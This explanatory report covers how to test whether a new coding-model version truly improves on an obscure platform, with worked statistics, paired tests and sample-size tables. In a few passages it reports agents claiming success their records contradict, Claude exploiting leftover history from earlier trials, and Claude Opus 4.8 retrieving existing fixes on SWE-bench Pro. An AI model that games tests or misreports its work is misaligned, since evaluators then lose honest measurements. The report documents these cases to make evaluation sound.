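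The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and agents have improved a lot since. METR (2026) reported on a follow-up that began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI cut the time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

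METR considers both estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. These missing tasks probably made AI look less helpful than it was, and METR thinks developers were likely working faster with AI by early 2026.

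People's estimates of the benefit have also grown. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The survey's respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although the trial found a slowdown at around that time. The respondents weren't the people in the trial, and they were asked about value, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

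Neither the trials nor the survey compared two model versions. But if experienced developers can be wrong about whether AI saves them time, and misjudge its effect by 39 percentage points, a small difference between versions is unlikely to show up in a general impression.

### Launch-day quotations

When a company releases a model, it often publishes praise from customers who tried it early. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) explains that a small group of customers gets access days before the public. They try pre-production versions on real work to find out what the model does well, where it fails and whether they can offer it to their own users. Anthropic therefore probably hears about failures as well as successes.

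Anthropic's Fable 5 launch post includes early feedback from customers who ran their own tests. A published rule for choosing such comments is hard to find. Without one, a reader can't tell whether ten favourable quotations were selected from the feedback of ten customers or fifty.

Selective quotation can mislead even if every quotation is honest. Suppose a new version is exactly as good as the old one, and 30 customers compare the two on their own tasks. By chance, the differences they measure vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. About half of the customers will see some improvement, and the five most favourable results will average a gain of about 7 points. If a launch page quoted only those five, customers would seem to agree strongly that the new version is better.

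The quotations are often too general to check. *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*, an Enterprise AI World article, quotes Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, praising the model's "autonomy and reliability" on long coding tasks. He doesn't name a specific task or an older version in the quotation, or give the number of attempts.

The payment company Stripe made a much more specific claim. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*, Stripe said that Fable 5 had migrated a Ruby codebase of 50 million lines in a day. That would be impressive, but Ruby is a well-known language, and a migration can consist largely of one change repeated thousands of times. To judge what the result means for a rare platform, a reader would need to know what kind of change it was, which tests covered it and how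 much Stripe's engineers had to correct.

Customers may also benefit from a successful launch. Anthropic describes Cursor as "an unusually neutral judge" because Cursor's product supports every major model. Cursor does have less reason than Anthropic to favour Claude, but it sells access to the models it judges, so it benefits when a new one attracts programmers.

### One success and five successes

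Even a completely accurate report of one success leaves a lot of uncertainty. Let $p$ be a version's chance of succeeding at a particular task, and suppose that beforehand every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After $n$ successes in $n$ independent tries, the probability that $p$ is below some value $x$ is

$$P(p < x) = x^{\,n+1}$$

The middle 95% of the possible values therefore runs from $0.025^{1/(n+1)}$ to $0.975^{1/(n+1)}$.

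| Result | 95% range for the success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 success in 1 try | 0.16 to 0.99 |
| 2 in 2 | 0.29 to 0.99 |
| 5 in 5 | 0.54 to 1.00 |
| 10 in 10 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| 20 in 20 | 0.84 to 1.00 |

One success rules out little except that the version almost always fails. The chance that it fails at this task more often than it succeeds is still one in four, since $0.5^2 = 0.25$. After five successes in a row, that chance is below 2%. Putting the bottom of the range at 0.90 takes about 34 successes in a row.

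A uniform prior is generous for an obscure platform. Someone who has watched several models fail on it might start with an expected success rate of 20%. If their uncertainty follows a Beta(1, 4) distribution, which gives more weight to low rates, one success raises the expected rate to only 33%, with a range of 5% to 72%.

Each of these ranges applies to one task under one set of conditions. Five successes on the same Oracle query are weak evidence that the model will get a different query right, since that one may depend on a different rule.

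### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures with similar names describe what happens over several tries. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

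A version that succeeds 80% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries (pass@5 = 0.9997), but it has only a one-in-three chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5 = 0.33).

The right measure depends on the job. A programmer who needs one working script, and can tell when it works, can run the agent five times and keep the best result. A company that uses an agent to send tax reports every day needs every run to succeed.

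An agent's average success rate over many tasks doesn't determine how many of them it solves on every attempt, or on at least one. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the DeepSWE-Preview agent repeatedly, and its average was 34.4%. If it had that same chance on every task, it would solve about 0.5% of the tasks five times out of five, and 88% at least once. The actual figures were 15.5% and 52.9%, so it solved some tasks fairly reliably and others hardly ever. A first-time success may therefore mean only that the task was one of the easier ones for that agent.

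Wang and colleagues repeated some of their long jobs. GPT-5.6 Sol added the same new features to a tutoring program, DeepTutor, in three separate sessions with the same settings, and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's three attempts to build an agent that repairs software bugs scored 0.0, 33.3 and 56.8.

### Which results people post

Readers online see only the attempts that somebody chose to write about. Suppose 200 people try a new version on an obscure platform and 30% succeed. If half of those who succeed post about it, but only a tenth of those who fail do, then 30 of the 44 posts, or about 68%, will be about successes.

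| | People | Posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeded | 60 | 30 |
| Failed | 140 | 14 |
| Total | 200 | 44 |

Of the 44 posts, 30 (68%) report success. A reader who took the posts as a fair sample would think the version succeeds more than twice as often as it does.

If people post a fraction $a$ of successes and a fraction $b$ of failures, the share of posts that report success is

$$\frac{ap}{ap + b(1-p)}$$

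A reader can see this share but not $a$ or $b$. The 68% could come from a true success rate of 68% if everyone is equally likely to post, or from a rate of about 10% if people are 20 times as likely to post a success as a failure. More posts don't help, because 4,400 posts chosen the same way would give the same 68%.

Posting habits can also change while the model stays the same. In the first week, people may want to show what a new version can do. Months later, they may expect success and post mainly when something goes wrong. If the same 200 people then posted only 5% of their successes and 20% of their failures, they would report 3 successes and 28 failures. The share of posts reporting success would fall from 68% to 10%.

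If the next version came out at that point and was no better, its launch-week posts would again be 68% positive. Readers would compare them with months of complaints about the old version and think the new version was much better. The gap would look even larger because people tend to try new versions on tasks the old one failed.

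## How can a controlled comparison separate platform knowledge from general coding skill?

Anyone who still has access to both versions can run them on the same tasks to see whether the new one does better, but the results won't show whether it knows more about the platform or has become a better programmer. A fuller test can separate these explanations by matching each obscure task with an equally hard task on a well-known platform, and by running both versions with and without the manual.

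### The protocol

1. Write down which result would change the decision. A company might switch if the new version solves at least ten percentage points more of its platform tasks when it has the manual.
2. Choose the platform tasks by a rule that ignores how either version performs, such as every fifth ticket from last year that involved the platform.
3. Write a mainstream twin for each one, meaning an equally hard task on a platform that current models know well.
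4. Write hidden tests that run on the real platform. Check that a correct solution passes them and that a plausible wrong one fails.
5. Fix the harness, effort setting, prompt, time limit, machine and copy of the documentation, so that only the model version differs.
6. Run both versions on every task, closed-book and open-book, at least three times each. Start every run from a clean copy of the files, and alternate the versions so that both work on the same days and at the same hours.
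7. Remove the version names, then grade.
8. Compare the versions task by task.

With 60 platform tasks, 60 twins and three runs of everything, this comes to 1,440 runs.

The written decision matters because the test produces several gains, and a tester who picks the main one afterwards will tend to pick the largest. If two versions are equally good, three independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have about a 14% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends a threshold equal to the smallest change that would alter the decision. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) is a precedent from outside coding. It tested whether models reject flawed problems, using valid twins of the flawed items, and the researchers fixed their main comparisons in writing before the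 main test.

A good twin for a platform task has the same algorithm, length and number of steps. For instance, the Oracle query for people without a phone could have a MySQL twin. To check that the tasks and their twins are otherwise equally hard, a tester can give a third model a sheet with every platform fact the tasks need. If that model still solves the twins much more often, the twins are easier for some other reason. Scores without the sheet can't show this, because missing platform knowledge should lower the scores on the platform tasks.

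In the closed-book runs, the model writes its program in one response and the grader runs it. A private framework should not be in any version's training data, so closed-book scores on it should be near zero. A higher score suggests that the framework's names are guessable or that its code has leaked.

In the open-book runs, the agent gets a saved copy of the manual and a live test platform, but not the open web. A tester can add a condition that puts the right manual page in the prompt, much as NovelAPIBench varied the parts of the documentation it supplied. If a version still fails, it is struggling to apply the facts rather than to find them.

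Faulty grading can hide differences between model versions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, then 95% after Anthropic fixed several faults and used a less restrictive harness. One fault was a grader that expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12.

The tester needs a working reference solution to confirm that a task can be solved. Anthropic says a task is usually broken if a leading model never solves it in many tries, but in closed-book work on an obscure platform, a score of zero may mean the model lacks the knowledge. The tester also can't use the agent's own report as the grade, because agents often claim success when their records show otherwise.

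The clean copies prevent a different kind of error. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the history that earlier trials had left in the project. Jarmak had to discard a planned comparison because one of the two systems would have received an altered copy of the code, which made its tasks different from the other system's even though they had the same names.

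Some runs will crash for reasons unrelated to the model. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble. A tester should decide beforehand how to treat such runs. One option is to repeat the task for both versions.

### An invented result

Suppose the test gives the results below. The figures are invented, and for simplicity the twins score the same with and without a manual.

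| Tasks | Old version | New version | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream twins | 70% | 85% | 15 | 0.89 |
| Platform tasks, closed-book | 30% | 33% | 3 | 0.14 |
| Platform tasks, open-book | 45% | 62% | 17 | 0.69 |

The new version is much better at ordinary programming but hardly better at platform tasks when it works from memory. When it has the manual and can run code, it improves about as much on platform tasks as it does on the twins. The simplest explanation is that its general skill has improved but it recalls little more about the platform. A programmer who works with the manual open should expect a real benefit from upgrading, while one who asks quick questions in a chat window probably won't notice much difference.

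The last column allows for the fact that a point is harder to gain near the top of the scale. A version that already solves 95% of the tasks can gain at most five points, however much it improves. The odds of success are the number of successes per failure, so 70% is 2.33 and 85% is 5.67. The gain in log-odds is the difference between their natural logarithms:

$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} - \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} \approx 1.73 - 0.85 \approx 0.89$$

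The open-book platform tasks improved slightly more than the twins in points but slightly less in log-odds, so it's safer to call the two gains similar. The closed-book gain is far smaller on both scales, so the conclusion about recall doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

Using log-odds doesn't fix a test that is too easy. A rise from 95% to 98% is a log-odds gain of 0.95, more than the twins' gain, but on 60 tasks it is only about two tasks. At 100% the log-odds are infinite. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a company that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's single-response tests missed the model's gains on longer work. Tasks that the older version solves perhaps a third to two thirds of the time are better. To avoid favoring either version, the tester can use a third model to judge the difficulty.

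A rough calculation separates knowledge from skill more directly. It assumes that solving a platform task requires both the facts and the skill to use them, that the two are independent, and that the twin's score measures the skill. Under these assumptions, the old version recalled the necessary facts for 30/70, or about 43%, of the tasks, and the new version for 33/85, or about 39%. With the manual, the old version had the necessary facts for 64% of the tasks and the new version for 73%.

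On these assumptions, the new version's recall of platform facts has not improved. Better programming alone would have raised the closed-book score to about 36%, so the three-point gain is not evidence of new knowledge. The new version may have become somewhat better at finding facts, but the log-odds don't show this. The condition with the page already in the prompt could help determine whether it has.

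### Counting the tasks on which the versions disagree

A paired comparison is more precise than a comparison of two overall scores, because it removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others. Take another invented result, this time with one run of each version on 60 tasks:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version passes | 34 | 5 |
| Old version fails | 14 | 7 |

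The old version solved 39 tasks (65%) and the new one 48 (80%), a gain of 15 percentage points. The two versions had the same result on 41 tasks, so those tasks provide no evidence about which version is better. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass-or-fail results, uses only the other 19.

If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The exact test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 5, in either direction:

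$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{19}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{19} \approx 0.064$$

Two equally good versions would therefore produce a split this uneven about 6% of the time. By the usual 5% convention, even a 15-point gain on 60 tasks isn't quite enough to rule out chance. The gain is still the best single estimate of the true difference, which could be anything from almost nothing to nearly 30 points, so the result doesn't show that the versions are equal.

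The common approximate version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.039 for the same data, which would make an unclear result significant. The two versions can lead to different conclusions even on large tests. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared two models on 10,042 questions and got 0.049 from the approximate test and 0.054 from the exact one. The exact test is easy to run and is the better choice when the two models' results differ on few questions.

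This table shows how many tasks only the new version must solve before the exact p-value falls below 0.05.

| Solved only by the old version | Solved only by the new version, at least |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 15 |

A small test can give a clear result if nearly all the disagreements go one way. In a worked example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method fixes 8 of 20 cases that another got wrong and breaks only 1, for a p-value of about 0.039.

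Many disagreements between versions are due to chance, because even a single version can give different verdicts on the same problem. In the study of flawed problems, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of one set of 18 on the first run and 8 on a retest. The totals were close, but its verdict changed on seven problems, with four rejected only on the first run and three only on the retest. Someone who thought the runs came from two different versions could have wrongly attributed all seven changes to differences between them.

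### How many tasks are enough

The number of tasks depends on the size of the gain $g$ that matters and on $d$, the share of tasks on which the versions disagree. For pass-or-fail results, Kotawala's formula comes to

$$N \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - g^2)}{g^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real gain of that size four times out of five. To detect a 10-point gain when the versions disagree on 30% of the tasks,

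$$N \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.30 - 0.01)}{0.01} \approx 228$$

so a tester needs about 230 tasks. With 60, the gain has to be about 19 points before the test can detect it this reliably. A smaller gain may still show up, but the test will miss it more often.

If the versions disagree less, a test with the same number of tasks can detect a smaller gain. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, used 200 questions. Two methods disagreed on 35 of them (17.5%), so the study could reliably detect only differences of about 8.3 points or more. For other pairs that disagreed on 2.5% to 7.5% of the questions, the same formula gives a limit of about 3 to 5 points. Two versions from one family may agree on most tasks, so it's worth estimating $d$ with a small pilot, then drawing fresh tasks for the real test.

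Splitting a test into small groups soon leaves too few items in each group to rank systems. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has only about 26 test items per language. If two systems disagree on 25% of those items, one would need a 34-point lead to rank higher at the benchmark's stricter 1% threshold. Their scores can differ by at most 25 points, so the researchers don't rank systems on single languages. Similarly, a tester with five tasks on each of twelve obscure libraries can report a result for obscure libraries in general, but not for each library.

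Sixty tasks may also provide much less information than 60 independent tasks would. If ten of them depend on Oracle's empty-string rule, whether a model remembers that rule can decide all ten results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a mathematics test with 250 questions, each translated into ten languages. Grouping each question with its translations raised the standard error of the score from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Varied tasks are the best protection, and the analysis should group tasks that share a fact.

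### What repeated runs add

Jarmak compared two agent configurations on five tasks and found an average lead of 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, including a lead of 0.300 on one task. After three runs of each configuration, the average lead fell to 0.0035. On the task with the 0.300 lead, both configurations scored 0.800 every time, so one unusually bad run had produced most of the apparent difference.

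Averaging several runs reduces this kind of noise, but it can't remove the luck involved in choosing the tasks. Miller's formula separates the two. If each version attempts $n$ tasks $K$ times, the variance of the measured gain is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right)$$

Here $\omega^2$ measures how much the true gain differs from task to task, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each version's results vary when it repeats a task. Running each task more times shrinks only the part that comes from $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, while adding tasks shrinks both parts.

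In Miller's example with 198 questions, ten runs instead of one reduce the smallest reliably detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The same illustrative values give these limits for 60 tasks:

| Runs of each task per version | Smallest gain detected 80% of the time |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 points |
| 3 | 17 points |
| 5 | 15 points |
| 10 | 14 points |
| No limit | 12 points |

The limit for a single run is higher than the 19 points above because Miller's values imply more disagreement between the versions. The first few repeats lower the limit a lot, but later ones have less effect. With 300 runs per version, the limit would be 11 points for 300 different tasks and 15 points for 60 tasks attempted five times each. Adding new tasks is therefore better than repeating old ones if the new tasks are easy to write, but on an obscure platform they rarely are. An expert may need a day to write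 one, while another run requires only money.

Repeated runs seem especially useful when the versions are similar. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that in paired comparisons, noise from rerunning the models usually exceeded noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, an older programming test with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a difference of about 11 points to reach the 5% threshold. Pairing the results and averaging over repeated runs cut that to 2 to 4 points for typical pairs of models.

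With a single task, a tester has to rely on repeated runs alone. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that detecting the larger model's advantage on their flight-delay task would take about 21 runs of each model. Even a 500-task benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified needs repeated runs when the difference is small. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement on it takes about nine complete runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36.

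With several runs per task, the tester no longer has one pass or fail for McNemar's test. It would be wrong to treat 60 tasks with five runs each as 300 separate tasks, since five runs on one Oracle query still test only that query. Instead, the tester works out each version's success rate on each task and subtracts. A method called the bootstrap then gives a range for the average gain:

1. Draw 60 tasks at random from the 60, allowing the same task to come up more than once. Keep all of a task's results from both versions together, and draw tasks that share a fact as one group.
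2. Calculate the average gain for that draw.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the range.

The tester samples each platform task together with its mainstream twin, then calculates the difference between the platform gain and the mainstream gain.

The difference between the two gains is noisier than either gain. If the old and new models' results differ on 30% of 60 tasks, with one run per task, each gain has a standard error of about 7 points. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 10 points. In the invented result, the twins gained 12 points more than the closed-book platform tasks, which would be only 1.2 standard errors. Detecting a gap this large reliably would take more than 300 platform tasks and as many twins with one run per task, or a little under 200 of each with five runs per task and Miller's values.

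A tester may therefore find a clear gain on the twins and no clear gain on the platform tasks without having shown that the two gains differ. Few private tests will be large enough to show a difference, which is a good reason to also check the run records for whether the agent wrote the right function name immediately or found it in the manual.

### Noise from the machine

Some of the variation between runs comes from the computer rather than the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for the same Claude model, in the same harness, on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different limits on memory and processing power. The model scored six points higher under the loosest limits than under the strictest.

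At the strictest setting, 5.8% of runs failed because of infrastructure errors, often when memory use briefly exceeded the limit. Tripling the limits cut these errors to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits raised the score by almost four more points. Agents could then use approaches that the stricter settings ruled out, such as installing large packages and running tests that need a lot of memory.

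The same resource limits can favour one model version over another. On a statistics task, some models began by installing several large Python packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and stayed within the limit. If a new version tends to use larger packages than the old one, a test machine with little memory could make it look worse than it would be on the programmer's own computer. The test machine should therefore resemble the computer the programmer will use.

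Anthropic's staff have also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because the service responds more slowly when it's busy, though they haven't measured the effect. Alternating the versions, rather than running the old one on Monday and the new one on Friday, protects against this. For public leaderboards, Anthropic suggests being sceptical of any lead below three points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

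### A version for one developer

One person can't write 230 tasks, but 10 to 20 are enough to notice a large change. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, because early changes to an agent often have large effects. It warns that more mature agents may need larger tests. Comparing two successive model versions may also require more tasks, since the versions may differ only slightly.

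A workable plan has 15 platform tasks and five twins. Each version attempts each platform task three times closed-book and three times open-book, and each twin three times open-book. That makes 210 runs. The 90 closed-book runs are single responses and cost little. A version passes a task if it succeeds in at least two of the three runs. The developer then counts the platform tasks that only one version passed and looks up the result in the table of wins and losses above.

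The two-out-of-three rule makes real differences easier to see. A version that succeeds on 80% of attempts at a task has about a 90% chance of passing it, while one that succeeds on 30% has about a 22% chance. If the new version's success rate rose from 30% to 80% on all 15 tasks, the developer would expect it to win about ten or eleven tasks and lose none, which is a clear result. If the rate rose only from 30% to 45%, the likely result is about five wins and two losses. Two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large almost half the time.

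Five twins are too few to measure general skill and are mainly there to reveal faults in the set-up. If the new version starts failing easy Python tasks, the likely cause is a wrong setting or an unsuitable harness.

The usual error bars are misleading on a test this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that standard formulas and the bootstrap both give ranges that are too narrow on small test sets. If a version passes all 15 tasks, the standard formula gives 100% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, gives 80% to 100%. Bootstrap ranges for 60 tasks are probably a bit too narrow as well.

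### Collecting tasks that a model failed

In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, the programmer Edward Yang suggests building a private benchmark during ordinary work, adding a task only when a leading model has failed it. This excludes tasks that are too easy, and few are impossibly hard because he expected a model to manage them. The failed program also helps with grading, since the new test has to reject it. The idea came from the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who made nearly 100 tests from past conversations with models.

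One of ezyang's tasks starts from a program that turns recordings of a command-line session into animated images. The model has to write a version that produces plain text instead. The model had the source code but failed to reproduce the program's rule for when to start a new frame. It got the rule right after ezyang explained how the program groups changes into frames. So it could apply the rule but hadn't worked it out from the code, and a platform test should look for this kind of difference.

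For work on an existing project, ezyang suggests recording the exact state of the code when the request was made, so that a later model can start from the same point. Files that list the exact version of every library help rebuild the rest of the environment. If the platform changes often, the developer should also save a copy of its manual.

Testing on tasks that the old version failed favours the new version, partly because some of those failures were bad luck. Evaluators can correct for that luck by excluding the original failures and running both versions equally often in fresh sessions.

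Some bias remains even after rerunning removes the effect of luck. Suppose each version reliably solves 70 of 100 tasks, and 50 of those are the same. The old version's failures make up a collection of 30 tasks. The new version solves 20 of them, and the old version solves none, however often it tries. The new version looks better, though the two are equally good, because the collection leaves out the 20 tasks that only the old version can solve. To include such tasks, the developer should also save some successful jobs, chosen by a fixed rule such as every tenth one. Failures from a third, unrelated model are another fairly neutral source.

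### Leaked answers and changed manuals

A model can pass a task by finding the answer instead of working it out. Cursor used an agent to check the records of successful SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, and found that the model had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of them. After Cursor blocked access to each project's history and restricted internet use, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus's lead grew from about 12 points to 19, so access to existing fixes had made the two models look closer than they were.

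Private tasks are safer, but they can leak too. A developer may paste a solution into a public forum, or leave the finished code in a folder that the agent can read. New tasks on the same platform help check for leaks, because a model version with knowledge of the platform should do about as well on them as on the original tasks.

If the manual has changed since the old model was tested, rerunning that model with the current manual shows how much of the improvement came from the manual.

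The table assumes that each change is larger than chance would explain.

| Mainstream twins | Platform, closed-book | Platform, open-book | What the pattern supports | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | Flat | Up | Better general skill, with little new recall | Whether the gain remains with the right page in the prompt |
| Up | Flat | Flat | Better general skill that doesn't help on this platform | Whether the agent opened the manual and could run its code |
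| Flat | Up | Flat or up | Better recall of the platform | Training cutoffs, and results on freshly written tasks |
| Flat | Flat | Up | Better use of the manual or of experiments | Whether both versions had the same manual and test platform |
| Up | Up | Up | Broad improvement, perhaps with some new recall | Whether the closed-book gain exceeds what better skill would produce |
| Flat | Up on older tasks, flat on fresh ones | Same as closed-book | Leaked tasks | Whether the solutions are public, or in files the agent can read |
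| Flat | Flat | Up with the current manual, flat with the saved one | Changed documentation | The old version's score with the current manual |
| Down | Down | Down | A fault in the set-up, or a worse version | Settings, time limits, memory and crashed runs |
| Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No verdict, which is different from "no change" | The smallest gain that the test could have detected |
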